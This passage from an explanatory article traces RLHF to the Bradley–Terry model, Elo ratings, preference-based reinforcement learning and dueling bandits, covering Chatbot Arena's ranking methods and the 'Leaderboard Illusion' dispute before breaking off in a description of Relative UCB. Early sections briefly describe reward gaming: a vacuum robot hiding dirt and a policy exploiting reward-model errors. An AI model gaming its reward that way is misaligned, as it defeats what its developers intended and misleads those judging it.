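# From Bradley–Terry Models and Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning to RLHF

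## What RLHF is and which earlier fields it draws on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's choices between alternatives. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People read two or more answers to the same question and choose the best. A neural network learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains to write answers with high scores. The method became famous in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the method as one part of a longer training process, which now also includes practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

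Most parts of RLHF are older than language models. The formula that links choices to scores dates from the 1920s, and the idea of training an agent on comparisons instead of numerical rewards had its own literature by 2011.

### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature. The thermostat has two actions, heater on and heater off, and it earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. The policy starts out random, and the temperature swings wildly. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the heater goes on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Because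 a room takes time to heat, an action now affects later rewards, so the algorithm has to maximize the sum of rewards over the whole run.

For a language model, the prompt (the user's question or instruction) is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the model is the policy, a network that assigns a probability to every possible answer. This problem is easier than the thermostat's in two ways. The policy starts as a model that has already learned to write from a vast body of text. And in the usual set-up the answer does not determine the next prompt, so each answer counts as a single choice with a single score, which researchers call a bandit problem. The hard part is the reward, because a line of code can compute the thermostat's reward from a thermometer reading, but there is no comparable way to measure how good an answer is.

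### Why people compare outputs

Rewards are hard to specify outside language too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the intention often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The survey also describes three other problems. A reward often has to guide the learner along the way as well as define the goal, and designers find it hard to balance the two. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in treatment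 planning, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. When several aims compete, someone has to weigh them against each other, and often nobody knows the weights. This last problem also arises for an answer that should be accurate, short, polite and safe.

One way to train a model without a reward is to have people write good answers for it to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that such demonstrations are expensive and that qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely determine a single correct response. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

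People could also score each answer out of 100. A score can carry far more information than a choice between two answers, which is a single bit, but scores are noisy because one person may give 70 to an answer that another gives 85. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of crowdsourcing tasks, in which scores were often significantly noisier per answer than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that which method has the lower worst-case error depends on the noise in each and the range of the true values, not on the number of items or answers. Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. When a program supplied the feedback instead, which removed human inconsistency, comparisons still worked much better than scores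 on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games. The case for comparisons therefore rests on evidence about how people judge, and it could fail for a task on which they score reliably.

### The three steps

In standard RLHF, people first write demonstrations, which are good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train a general language model to imitate them. The trained model can already follow instructions. A fixed copy of it usually serves as the reference policy, which developers use to measure how much later training changes the model.

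In the second step, the developers build the reward model. They let a language model generate two or more answers to each prompt and ask people which one they prefer. Then they train a network to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. According to Liu and colleagues, this network is often itself a language model in which the layer that predicts the next word has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

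The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because no person needs to read these answers, a limited number of human comparisons can support a lot of training. But the reward model only estimates what people like, so a policy trained to maximize the score without restraint can end up exploiting the model's errors. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

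The last two steps rely mainly on three pieces of mathematics. The first is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100%, and large negative numbers approach 0%. The second is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption behind most reward models, which applies this function to the difference between two scores. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73% of the time.

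Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B three times and B to A once. If A had a 50% chance of winning each comparison, the probability of that exact record would be about 6%. If A had a 75% chance, the probability would be 10.5%, and no other chance of A winning gives a higher one. The logistic function returns 75% when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, so the estimated gap is about 1.1. Training a reward model fits the scores to all comparisons together. Because the network computes scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

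The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each possible answer's new probability to its old one, then averaging these logarithms weighted by the new probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives a formal answer half the time and a chatty one the other half, while the trained policy gives the chatty one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be 0. Developers subtract a multiple of this number from the reward. The larger the multiplier, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase the reward.

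### Three source fields

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF to Bentham's idea that all pleasures and pains can be weighed and to the engineering of control systems. The use of comparisons has a narrower range of origins.

Statisticians who study paired comparisons work out how to rate a set of items, such as chess players, wines or academic journals, when the only data are records of which item beat which. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) says that the subject developed little for about 25 years after it began in the 1920s, then became an active field in the 1950s and 1960s, with much of the work done in psychology. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that statisticians in this tradition often assume that the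 choice of which items to compare does not depend on how good the items are.

Research on dueling bandits drops that separation. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option and receives a number. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and sees only which one wins. The learner chooses each pair itself, so it must balance trying uncertain options against settling on those that have done well. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field and lists online search and crowdsourcing among its applications. The field's main results are theorems that bound either the learner's regret (its total loss from not always choosing the best option) or its sample complexity (the number of comparisons it needs).

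Preference-based reinforcement learning applies comparisons to problems where actions have later consequences. A person compares two trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and the algorithm must find a policy that fits such judgments. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* as a first step toward combining reinforcement learning with preference learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rankings and comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning. It adds that the two names long overlapped and that "RLHF" came into use only around 2021 and 2022. Some authors, including Kaufmann and colleagues, now use "RLHF" for learning from any kind of human feedback, including corrections and written comments,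 though the narrower sense covers only comparisons.

The three fields did not contribute equally. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper most later work cites as the starting point of RLHF, credit the Bradley–Terry model and a series of papers on preference-based reinforcement learning, but they cite no work on dueling bandits. There is therefore no visible sign that whatever RLHF shares with that field came through their paper.

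The main dates are these:

- 1927: The psychologist Louis Thurstone publishes a statistical model of how people compare two things.
- 1928 or 1929: The mathematician Ernst Zermelo publishes a method for rating chess players from their results. Hamilton and colleagues give the earlier year, Fang and colleagues the later.
- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrive at Zermelo's formula independently, and it takes their names.
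- 1959: The psychologist Duncan Luce derives the formula from an axiom, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer.
- 2009: Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims publish early work on the dueling bandit problem.
- 2011: Riad Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train deep neural networks on people's comparisons of short video clips.
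- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to language models.
- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues use it to train a model that writes summaries.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and later in the year releases ChatGPT.

### Four senses of survival

A chess rating method from the 1920s and a chat assistant of the 2020s share an equation, but we can infer little from this alone about how much of the surrounding theory still applies. Lambert and colleagues warn that assumptions inherited from earlier technologies can become blind spots, and they distinguish the premises that researchers in a field state from those they only act on. For a history of RLHF, it helps to further divide what RLHF inherited into formulas, unstated assumptions, procedures and guarantees.

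Of the things RLHF takes from earlier fields, formulas are the easiest to trace, since anyone can look for them in the code. To train a reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer). This is maximum likelihood estimation for the Bradley–Terry model, except that a neural network computes the scores, whereas Zermelo estimated a separate strength for each player.

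Giving each item a single score implicitly rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Fang and colleagues point to rock–paper–scissors as an example of such a circle. Equal scores for the three moves predict a 50% chance for every pairing, and any other scores get at least one pairing backwards. Training on such data will still produce scores.

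Wirth and colleagues describe a cycle from preference-based reinforcement learning. An agent produces behavior, an expert compares samples of it, an algorithm fits a numerical function to the expert's judgments, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method improves the policy against that function. The second and third steps of RLHF follow the same procedure, with a reward model as the function.

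A theoretical guarantee applies to a deployed system only if the system meets the theorem's conditions. Under a typical theorem on dueling bandits, a learner will identify the best of K options with a stated probability after a bounded number of comparisons. The results that Busa-Fekete and colleagues survey assume that the chance of one option beating another stays fixed and that each outcome is independent of earlier ones. But people's preferences drift over time, as Lambert and colleagues note, and the possible answers to a prompt do not form a short fixed list. The developer of a chat assistant therefore cannot cite such a theorem as a guarantee about the product.

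## The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons

Statisticians worked out when Bradley–Terry scores exist and how uncertain they are. They also developed ways to detect a bad fit and to choose which pairs to compare.

### Where the formula came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People who repeatedly judge the same two specimens do not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone used this inconsistency as his data. He assumed that each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever makes the better impression at the time. A specimen that wins 99% of the time therefore has a typical value far above the other's, while one that wins 55% of the time is only slightly above. To convert these percentages into distances, Thurstone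 spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

The general version of Thurstone's law gives each specimen its own amount of fluctuation and allows a judge's impressions of the two specimens to be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both, while a very fine specimen may make its neighbor look worse. The simplest version, Case V, ignores these effects and assumes that all the fluctuations are equal. Thurstone also applied the method to groups of judges, which he thought safe if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". RLHF also pools the choices of many people, so the same condition applies.

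Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank chess players who had not all faced the same opponents. His paper, later published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), starts from the usual tournament, where all players meet equally often and are ranked by their number of wins. Without that balance, a player can rank higher by facing weaker opponents. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength and assumed that a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. He then estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker had won. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, notes that Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and that the researchers who developed the same model in the 1950s may not have known his paper.

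In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry wrote for people who run experiments, such as taste tests, in which no judge can reliably assess every item at one sitting. An incomplete block design gives each judge a small selection of the items, and the selections overlap. Bradley and Terry studied selections of two items, the smallest possible, and arrived at Zermelo's formula. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to experimenters to compare the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale. Reward models now estimate these logarithms as scores.

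Under Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, removing items from a menu does not change the odds of choosing one remaining item over another. If p(i) is the probability of choosing item i from the full menu, the probability of choosing it from a shorter menu is p(i) divided by the sum of the p values of the items on that shorter menu. For a menu of two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with p(i) as the strength of item i.

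A standard counterexample involves a traveler who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. Suppose the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so if the traveler doesn't care about color, all three options get a probability of one third. But such a traveler would still take the car half the time. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce accepted that in complex choices, which people make in stages, the result probably depends on how they group the options along the way.

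Robin Plackett extended the formula in 1975 to complete rankings, such as the finishing order of a horse race. The Plackett–Luce model uses Luce's rule to give the probability of choosing the winner from all the runners, then the runner-up from those that remain, and so on down to last place. The probability of a ranking is the product of these choice probabilities. With two runners, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

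### From noisy impressions to probabilities

Write π_i for the strength of option i and s_i = ln π_i for its score. The model then has two equivalent forms:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_i gives 1/(1 + π_j/π_i), and π_j/π_i is e^(−(s_i − s_j)).

Thurstone's fluctuating impressions lead to the same formula if the noise has a different shape. Let option i make an impression equal to s_i plus noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), so the chance that i's impression falls below x is exp(−π_i e^(−x)). Option i wins if its impression lands at some value x and j's impression falls below x. Adding up these cases over all x gives

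P(i beats j) = ∫ exp(−π_j e^(−x)) · π_i e^(−x) exp(−π_i e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of π_i e^(−(π_i + π_j)t) from zero to infinity, which equals π_i / (π_i + π_j).

According to Hamilton and colleagues, Thompson and Singh gave a psychological argument for the Gumbel curve in 1967. Suppose an impression combines many small stimuli. If the person responds to the average of these stimuli, the impression follows a normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If the person responds to the strongest stimulus, the impression follows a Gumbel curve for most common kinds of stimuli, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

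The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models rarely differ much in practice. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 trials and B beats C in 7 of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the Bradley–Terry score gaps are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln(7/3) = 0.85. They add up to a gap of 2.23 between A and C, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability σ(2.23), or about 90%, even though no trial compared them. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same trials. Strengths of 28, 7 and 3 express the same Bradley–Terry result, since 28/(28 + 3) is also about 90%, and with them the Plackett–Luce model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 28/38 × 7/10, or 52%.

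The two models give very different odds when the options are far apart in strength. If four players are ranked so that each beats the next 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the bottom player will beat the top player once in 730 games, while Thurstone's model predicts once in about 17,000. It is hard to tell the models apart using data from closely matched pairs, so predictions about extreme gaps depend on which model the analyst picked.

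### Fitting the scores, and Elo's shortcut

Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j, and n_ij the number of times anyone compared them. The logarithm of the probability of the whole record, leaving out a constant, is

ℓ(s) = Σ over pairs of [w_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j) + w_ji ln σ(s_j − s_i)].

Its slope with respect to one score is

∂ℓ/∂s_i = Σ over j of [w_ij − n_ij σ(s_i − s_j)],

which is the number of comparisons that i won minus the number the current scores predict. Raising a score improves the fit as long as the option has won more often than predicted. At the maximum, every option has exactly as many predicted wins as actual ones. The function has a single peak, so a method that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower one.

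Zermelo maximized the likelihood with an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each strength from the current values of the others. The algorithm always reaches the maximum when one exists, but often slowly. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) finds that a closely related algorithm may need less computation. Glickman notes that the problem is also an ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves quickly.

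Chess federations needed something simpler, because they rate large numbers of players whose abilities change. The physicist Arpad Elo, whose book on the subject is *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), devised the system that American chess adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation about a decade later. In its now common logistic form, the rating R_A of a player A changes after a game against B as follows:

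new R_A = R_A + K × (result − E), where E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each game, Elo adds K(result − E) to player A's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted chance that A wins, and K sets the size of the change. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, with one unit of score equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. For a single game, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score is result − E, so an Elo update is one step of gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the latest game. A value of K = 32 corresponds to a step size of 0.18 in score units. With that K, when two equally rated players meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16.

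Gradient training of a reward model works similarly. Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with a gradient on the score difference of size 0.9 if the model gave the chosen answer a 10% chance, and 0.1 if the model gave it 90%. But the update changes the network's weights, so it also changes the scores of other answers.

### What the model assumes

The model gives each option a single score and treats the outcomes of different comparisons as independent given the scores. Using a single score rules out cycles like the one in rock–paper–scissors, and the model also restricts how often each option can win. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The strong version requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two win rates. In the example, a 75%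 win rate for A over C would satisfy only the weak version, while 85% would satisfy both. The Bradley–Terry model requires about 90%, because the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for circular patterns in people's choices. One experiment used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before with a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Tversky drew the probabilities as shaded parts of a circle, so people could hardly see the difference between neighboring gambles. Eight students, picked from 18 because they had seemed prone to circular choices, judged every pair 20 times. Most of them tended to take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors and the better chance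 when the gambles were far apart. They therefore usually chose the first gamble over the second, the second over the third and so on, but the last over the first.

Since Tversky selected the students, his experiment shows that people can make circular choices, but not how often they do. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most such data also fit people whose preferences are transitive at any moment but change from one occasion to the next. Even if they are right, a model with one fixed score per option can fail, because a mixture of transitive orders can produce circular majorities.

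The model also has no fixed zero point, because adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Zermelo dealt with this by making the strengths add up to 100, and statisticians today often set one option's score to zero. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Two separate studies of drinks can share a scale only if at least one drink appears in both. In RLHF, people normally compare answers to the same prompt, so we cannot tell from their choices alone whether an answer that scores 2 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1 on another. The best of several bad answers may also get a high score.

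### What statisticians supplied with the formula

If A has beaten B ten times out of ten, a larger gap between their scores always makes the record more probable, so the estimated gap grows without limit. In 1957 Lester Ford published a condition that prevents this: however the options are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. When this holds, exactly one set of scores fits the results best, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero. Zermelo had already shown how to split a tournament that fails the condition into parts that can each be ranked. Later remedies include a penalty on extreme scores and a prior distribution, which encodes a guess about the scores before any results arrive.

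If every answer had its own score, a typical RLHF dataset would fail Ford's test, because many answers appear in only one comparison, so they have either no wins or no losses. A reward model doesn't fit a separate score to each answer, so Ford's theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether its scores stay moderate depends on the network and on how long developers train it.

Estimates from a small record are imprecise. The squared standard error of the gap between A and B is one over the wins plus one over the losses, or 1/8 + 1/2. For B and C it is 1/7 + 1/3. Adding these gives the squared standard error of the gap between A and C, so the standard error is 1.05 and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 0.2 to 4.3. The predicted probability that A beats C is 90%, with a corresponding interval of 54% to 99%.

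Cattelan illustrates the calculations with a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs and said which of each pair they would prefer for a semester abroad. A Thurstone model with Stockholm fixed at zero gives scores of 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris, 0.33 for Barcelona, 0.33 for St. Gallen, and 0.24 for Milan. It predicts that 66% prefer London to Paris, which matches the survey if each undecided student counts as half a vote for either side. Before rounding, Barcelona scores slightly higher than St. Gallen, even though St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134, because the scores also reflect how both did against the other universities. Each student judged many pairs, however, and one student's answers are unlikely to be independent. Cattelan considers models that allow for this more realistic but hard to compute.

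A test of fit measures how well the scores reproduce the results of individual pairings. Six universities have 15 pairings but only five free scores, which leaves ten independent checks. The example with A, B and C has two pairings and two free scores, so the model always fits perfectly and those 20 trials cannot test it. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 8 of 10 trials, the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 5 wins out of 10 for every pairing. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the sum of each count times the logarithm of the count divided by its prediction, is then 11.6. If the model were true, a value above 3.8 would occur 5% of the time.

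The last element is the choice of pairs. Zermelo proved that when every pair of players meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their win counts. The model's ranking can differ from the win counts only when the schedule is uneven, and then the schedule has to connect all the players for their strengths to be comparable. A comparison gives more information about the gap between two scores when the players are closely matched. The information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match with a 90% favorite.

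### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models now called Arena, still uses most of these methods. A visitor to the site types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site started in April 2023 with Elo ratings but switched to Bradley–Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). An Elo rating gives recent games more weight, which suits an improving chess player but wastes data on a model that stays the same. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Its ranking code is now public, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries up to late October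 2026.

Chiang and colleagues define their target as the Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if people compared all pairs equally often, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. They give votes on rarely shown pairs more weight to make up for uneven sampling. Their confidence intervals use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The method ranks one language model below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a plain rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the intervals allow.

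Chiang and colleagues also proposed picking pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, while their method needed 4,400. For the scores, the reduction was small, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. To check vote quality, they had graduate students fact-check and judge a sample of the same answers. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

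In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's practices break the Bradley–Terry model's conditions. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their main complaint was that developers could privately test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

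Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, and that a simulation in which private testing raised scores by as much as 100 points used an arbitrary amount of noise. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note supporting Arena's position, the bias fades as new votes come in.

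Both sides have a point. A 17-point gap predicts a win rate of only 52%, and it is ordinary noise when the margins of error are roughly ±20 points. But picking the highest-scoring variant turns that noise into an advantage. With the same margins, keeping the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 adds about 20. Votes cast after the release remove the advantage only gradually. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address this cherry-picking. Arena still allows multiple variants, but according to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it marks a previously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

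Singh and colleagues also found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, which is a different aim from reducing uncertainty. Reweighting can in principle correct for this imbalance, but the intervals for rarely shown models remain wide. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results.

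Model retirement is harder to correct for. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47 entries. A retired model can be compared with newer ones only through opponents that both have faced, so its position depends on the assumption that odds multiply along the chain of comparisons. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, Arena promises to publish a list of all retired models.

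Other critics accept the sampling but doubt how much the ranking means. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searches for the most influential votes and shows that removing very few of them can reorder the top places. Confidence intervals don't measure this weakness, because they describe random variation between samples, not the worst case. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that visitors' standards have risen. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, a rise that affects all models equally leaves every score unchanged. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. The expert check gives this some support, because visitors overlooked errors, but their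 fairly high agreement with the fact-checking experts suggests that the leaderboards don't measure only persuasiveness.

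## Dueling bandits and regret guarantees

The dueling bandit problem comes from web search. A search engine company wants to know which of several rankers, programs that order documents by how well they fit a query, its users like best. The usual approach was to pay people to label documents as relevant or irrelevant. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, objected that such labels are expensive and don't account for who is searching. Clicks are free, but they don't measure quality directly, because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant.

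Clicks are more informative when the engine uses them to compare two rankers on the same page. In 2008 Filip Radlinski and colleagues showed how to do this by interleaving, which means mixing both rankers' results into a single list. In a common version, the rankers take turns adding their best remaining document, a coin flip decides which goes first, and the ranker whose documents attract more clicks wins. Since neither ranker gets the better positions on average, the clicks provide a noisy preference between the two, though not a score for either.

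Each of these comparisons involves a real user, who gets worse results whenever the engine tests a poor ranker. Yue and Joachims therefore wanted a sequence of comparisons that leads to a nearly optimal ranker without showing users clearly bad results.

### How to count the loss

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues (conference version 2009, journal version 2012), studies a fixed list of K options. In its example, the options are the rankers built into a search system that a company has just installed on its internal network. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two options, possibly the same one twice, and sees only which one wins. Option i beats option j with a fixed but unknown probability p_ij, and the outcomes of different rounds are independent.

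Suppose option 1 beats every other option more than half the time. Its gap over option i is Δ_i = p_1i − ½, with Δ_1 = 0. If the learner picks i and j in round t, the regret for that round is

r_t = (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2,

and the total regret R_T is the sum of r_t over all T rounds. If the best option beats the two chosen ones 60% and 70% of the time, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the round costs 0.15. A thousand such rounds cost 150. The 2009 conference paper adds the two gaps instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.

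The learner can't observe its regret, because it doesn't know which option is best. A round adds no regret only if the learner compares the best option with itself, which yields no information, so every informative comparison adds regret.

Yue and colleagues also defined weak regret, which counts only the smaller of the two gaps, so a learner incurs no regret as long as one of its two picks is the best option. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, a later paper by Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, studies this measure. Weak regret suits a service whose users can ignore the worse option. It suits interleaving less well, because a bad ranker's documents take up space in the list that everyone sees.

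### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, eliminates options until one is left and uses that one for the remaining rounds. It needs to know T in advance, and it works as follows:

1. Pick an option at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining option in turn, over and over, and record its win rate against each.
3. After n comparisons with an option, the margin of error is √(ln(TK²)/n). Remove every option that the candidate leads by more than this margin, meaning that its win rate exceeds 50% by more than the margin.
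4. If some option leads the candidate by more than the margin, make it the new candidate. Remove the old candidate and every option that trailed it, even slightly. Then start new records.
5. Stop when only one option is left.

With six options and a million rounds, ln(TK²) is 17.4. A 70% win rate then exceeds 50% by more than the margin after about 435 comparisons, a 60% win rate after about 1,740, and a 55% win rate after about 6,960. When the candidate is the best option, halving its gap over a rival quadruples the number of comparisons but halves the regret from each, so the total regret doubles.

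The shortcut in step 4 removes options without enough direct evidence against them. It is safe if the options have a complete order and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because an option that clearly beats the old candidate is then very unlikely to be worse than an option that was losing to that candidate. The proof also uses the stochastic triangle inequality, under which A's gap over C is at most A's gap over B plus B's gap over C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. With the win rates of 80%, 70% and 90% from the earlier example, the largest gap is 0.40. This is at least the larger of the other two gaps, 0.30, as strong stochastic transitivity requires, and at most their sum, 0.50, as the triangle inequality requires.

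Under these assumptions, Yue and colleagues proved that the expected regret is O((K/ε) log T), where ε is the gap between the two best options and O(·) omits a constant factor. Without the shortcut, their bound has an extra factor of log K. They also proved a matching lower bound of Ω((K/ε) log T), which means that every algorithm has regret that grows at least this fast, up to a constant, on some problems that meet all the assumptions.

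In 2011 Yue and Joachims published Beat the Mean, an algorithm that tolerates some violations of strong transitivity. The parameter γ measures how badly the condition fails, and γ = 1 means that it holds. The regret bound grows with the seventh power of γ, so it is 128 times as large at γ = 2 as at γ = 1. The user also has to supply γ, which is hard to know before collecting the data.

### Relative UCB

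*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014) dropped most of these assumptions. Its algorithm, Relative UCB, requires only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Preferences among the other options may form cycles, and the algorithm does not need T as an input.

Relative UCB keeps an optimistic estimate of every win rate. If option i has won w_ij of its n_ij comparisons with option j by round t, the estimate is

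u_ij = w_ij/n_ij + √(α ln t / n_ij),

where α is a setting greater than ½. The second term is large for pairs that the algorithm has rarely compared.

In each round, the algorithm first lists the options that could still be the best, meaning those whose optimistic estimate of beating each rival is at least ½, and draws a champion from the list. If the list has previously shrunk to a single option and that option has stayed on it ever since, that option becomes champion with probability ½. Otherwise every option on the list has the same chance. Next, the algorithm chooses as opponent the option with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion. The champion's estimate against itself is fixed at ½, so it faces itself only when no rival has a higher estimate. Finally, the algorithm compares the two and updates the record.

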